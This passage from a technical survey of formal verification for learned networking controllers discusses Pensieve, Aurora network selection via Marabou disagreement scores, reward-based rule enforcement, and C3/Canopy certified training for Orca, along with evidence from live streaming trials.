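Eliyahu and colleagues regard monitoring and verification as complementary. A monitor reacts after a problem has begun, whereas verification can rule out a specified failure in advance. In the Pensieve counterexamples from 2021, for example, the longest video has nine chunks, so it would end before the detector of unfamiliar conditions had enough data. The detector needs 14 throughput measurements for its first complete sample and 16 before it can raise three alarms in a row. It also uses only throughput, so it cannot detect that a video is unusually short.

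### Choosing among trained networks

Networks with similar rewards can behave very differently, so a designer can train many and keep the best. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to select networks without specifying the right action for any input. They assumed that good networks tend to make similar decisions, while bad ones make different mistakes.

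For each pair of networks, the solver finds the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a chosen range. A network's disagreement score is the average of its largest differences from the others. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until the scores are similar or it reaches a set number of rounds. Suppose the largest difference is 2 between networks A and B, 10 between A and C, and 9 between B and C. The scores are 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 9.5 for C, so the method removes C first.

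The main Aurora experiment started with 16 networks that had earned high rewards in training conditions. The researchers then tested these networks on links with shallow buffers, where the sender began at up to eight times the link's capacity, compared with at most 1.5 times in training. Only seven performed well. The method removed all nine that failed and four of the seven good ones, leaving three.

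The Aurora experiments took 24,000 solver queries, and all but 12 finished within 12 hours. Amir and colleagues also tried gradient searches for large differences between the networks' outputs, which needed less computation. For the same 16 networks, a one-step search underestimated the largest difference in 50 of the 120 pairs, and a multi-step search did so in 16. With either search, two of the three elimination rules still removed every bad network, but the third left one in the final set. For a second group of Auroras, the one-step search worked with all three rules. The solver therefore made the selection more reliable, but an approximate search was often good enough.

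Agreement is weak evidence of good behaviour if the networks share a gap in their training. If every candidate slows down on an idle link, comparing their outputs there won't reveal the fault. Good networks can also disagree sharply. Among the networks that the method eliminated in the main experiment, the largest difference in output averaged 20.67 for pairs of good networks and 26.22 for pairs of bad ones. If one network outputs 0 and another 20.67, Aurora's formula leaves the first sender's rate unchanged and raises the second's by 52 per cent.

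### Building requirements into training

A designer can also put a requirement into the reward. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) did this to stop Aurora from taking bandwidth from other senders. Its rule forbade three rate increases in a row. When Aurora broke the rule, a penalty of 4.5 points replaced the normal reward for that step. Penalties below 2 had too little effect, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted Aurora's main task.

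During training, ordinary Aurora broke the rule in 9 to 11 per cent of steps. Adding the penalty cut this to about 0.34 per cent, and the overall reward ended up similar. But training took about 40,000 epochs instead of 3,000. This may be because Aurora's inputs do not include its past actions, so the network has no direct record of whether it has just raised the rate twice.

These counts come from simulation and do not prove that the remaining violations are harmless or rare elsewhere. A whiRL query over three consecutive states could search for them. The rule is also narrow, since a sender that always slowed down would obey it. The program that enforced the rule received Aurora's actions but not the delay or loss, so it could not express any of whiRL's four requirements for Aurora.

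Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) went further in *C3* by running a formal check at every training step. They applied their method, later renamed Canopy, to Orca, a congestion controller that adjusts the congestion window (the amount of data in transit) suggested by TCP CUBIC. Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the suggested window by 2^(2a), a factor between 1/4 and 4.

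Orca had a fault similar to Aurora's. On one test link with low delay, CUBIC computed a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it below 50. Yang and colleagues therefore required that the window not shrink when recent queueing delays are all low, and not grow when they are all high.

C3 uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range that contains every output the network could produce for the delays in question. Interval arithmetic is fast but can make this range too wide. Like α,β-CROWN, C3 gets tighter limits by dividing the input region. During training, it splits the range of delays into five parts.

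The network then earns a score equal to the fraction of the output range that meets the requirement. If the window could change by anything from −2 to +6 and must not shrink, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Unlike a yes-or-no result, a partial score shows whether training is bringing the network closer to a proof. In the best version, this score had a weight of 25 per cent and Orca's usual reward 75 per cent.

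Yang and colleagues tested C3 on 22 emulated links, four of them based on recordings of real networks. They counted the time steps at which the check fully proved each requirement:

| Requirement | Steps certified with C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| do not shrink the window when delays are low | 62 to 71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| do not grow the window when delays are high | 50 to 66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
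| change the window by at most 1% under 5% noise | 44 to 70% | under 5% of steps for Orca |

With large buffers, C3 also had a measured 95th-percentile queueing delay 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, while using a comparable share of the link's capacity.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce a network that satisfies a requirement on all inputs. A step without a certificate may still be safe, because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of outputs. The certificates are also narrower than whiRL's proofs. Each one varies the delays but keeps the other inputs at their measured values, so it applies only to the conditions at that moment. An UNSAT answer from whiRL covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, and a designer can obtain it before deployment.

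### Evidence from live services

Almost all of these results come from simulated or emulated networks. One exception is Yan and colleagues' Puffer trial, published in 2020, a randomised experiment on a live video-streaming service. Rotman and colleagues cite it as evidence that Pensieve performs badly when conditions differ from those in training, and that the Buffer-Based rule works remarkably well across many kinds of network. Their own experiments gave similar results. The trial supports the general worry behind verification, but poor average performance does not show that viewers encountered the specific faults solvers found.

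The paper on the trial advocates training controllers on data from the live service. Rotman et al. and Eliyahu et al. reply that this would not remove the problem, because routes change, equipment fails and new senders appear after training ends.

Large companies have shown interest in learned controllers. The 2020 paper on video adaptation at Facebook describes one for the company's own platform. It is less clear whether any operator has verified such a controller with a solver before deploying it. Eliyahu and colleagues call the opacity of neural networks a major obstacle to deployment and offer whiRL as a way to reduce it, but neither they nor Kazak and colleagues name an operator that has used their tools before deployment. Operators could have run such checks without publishing them.
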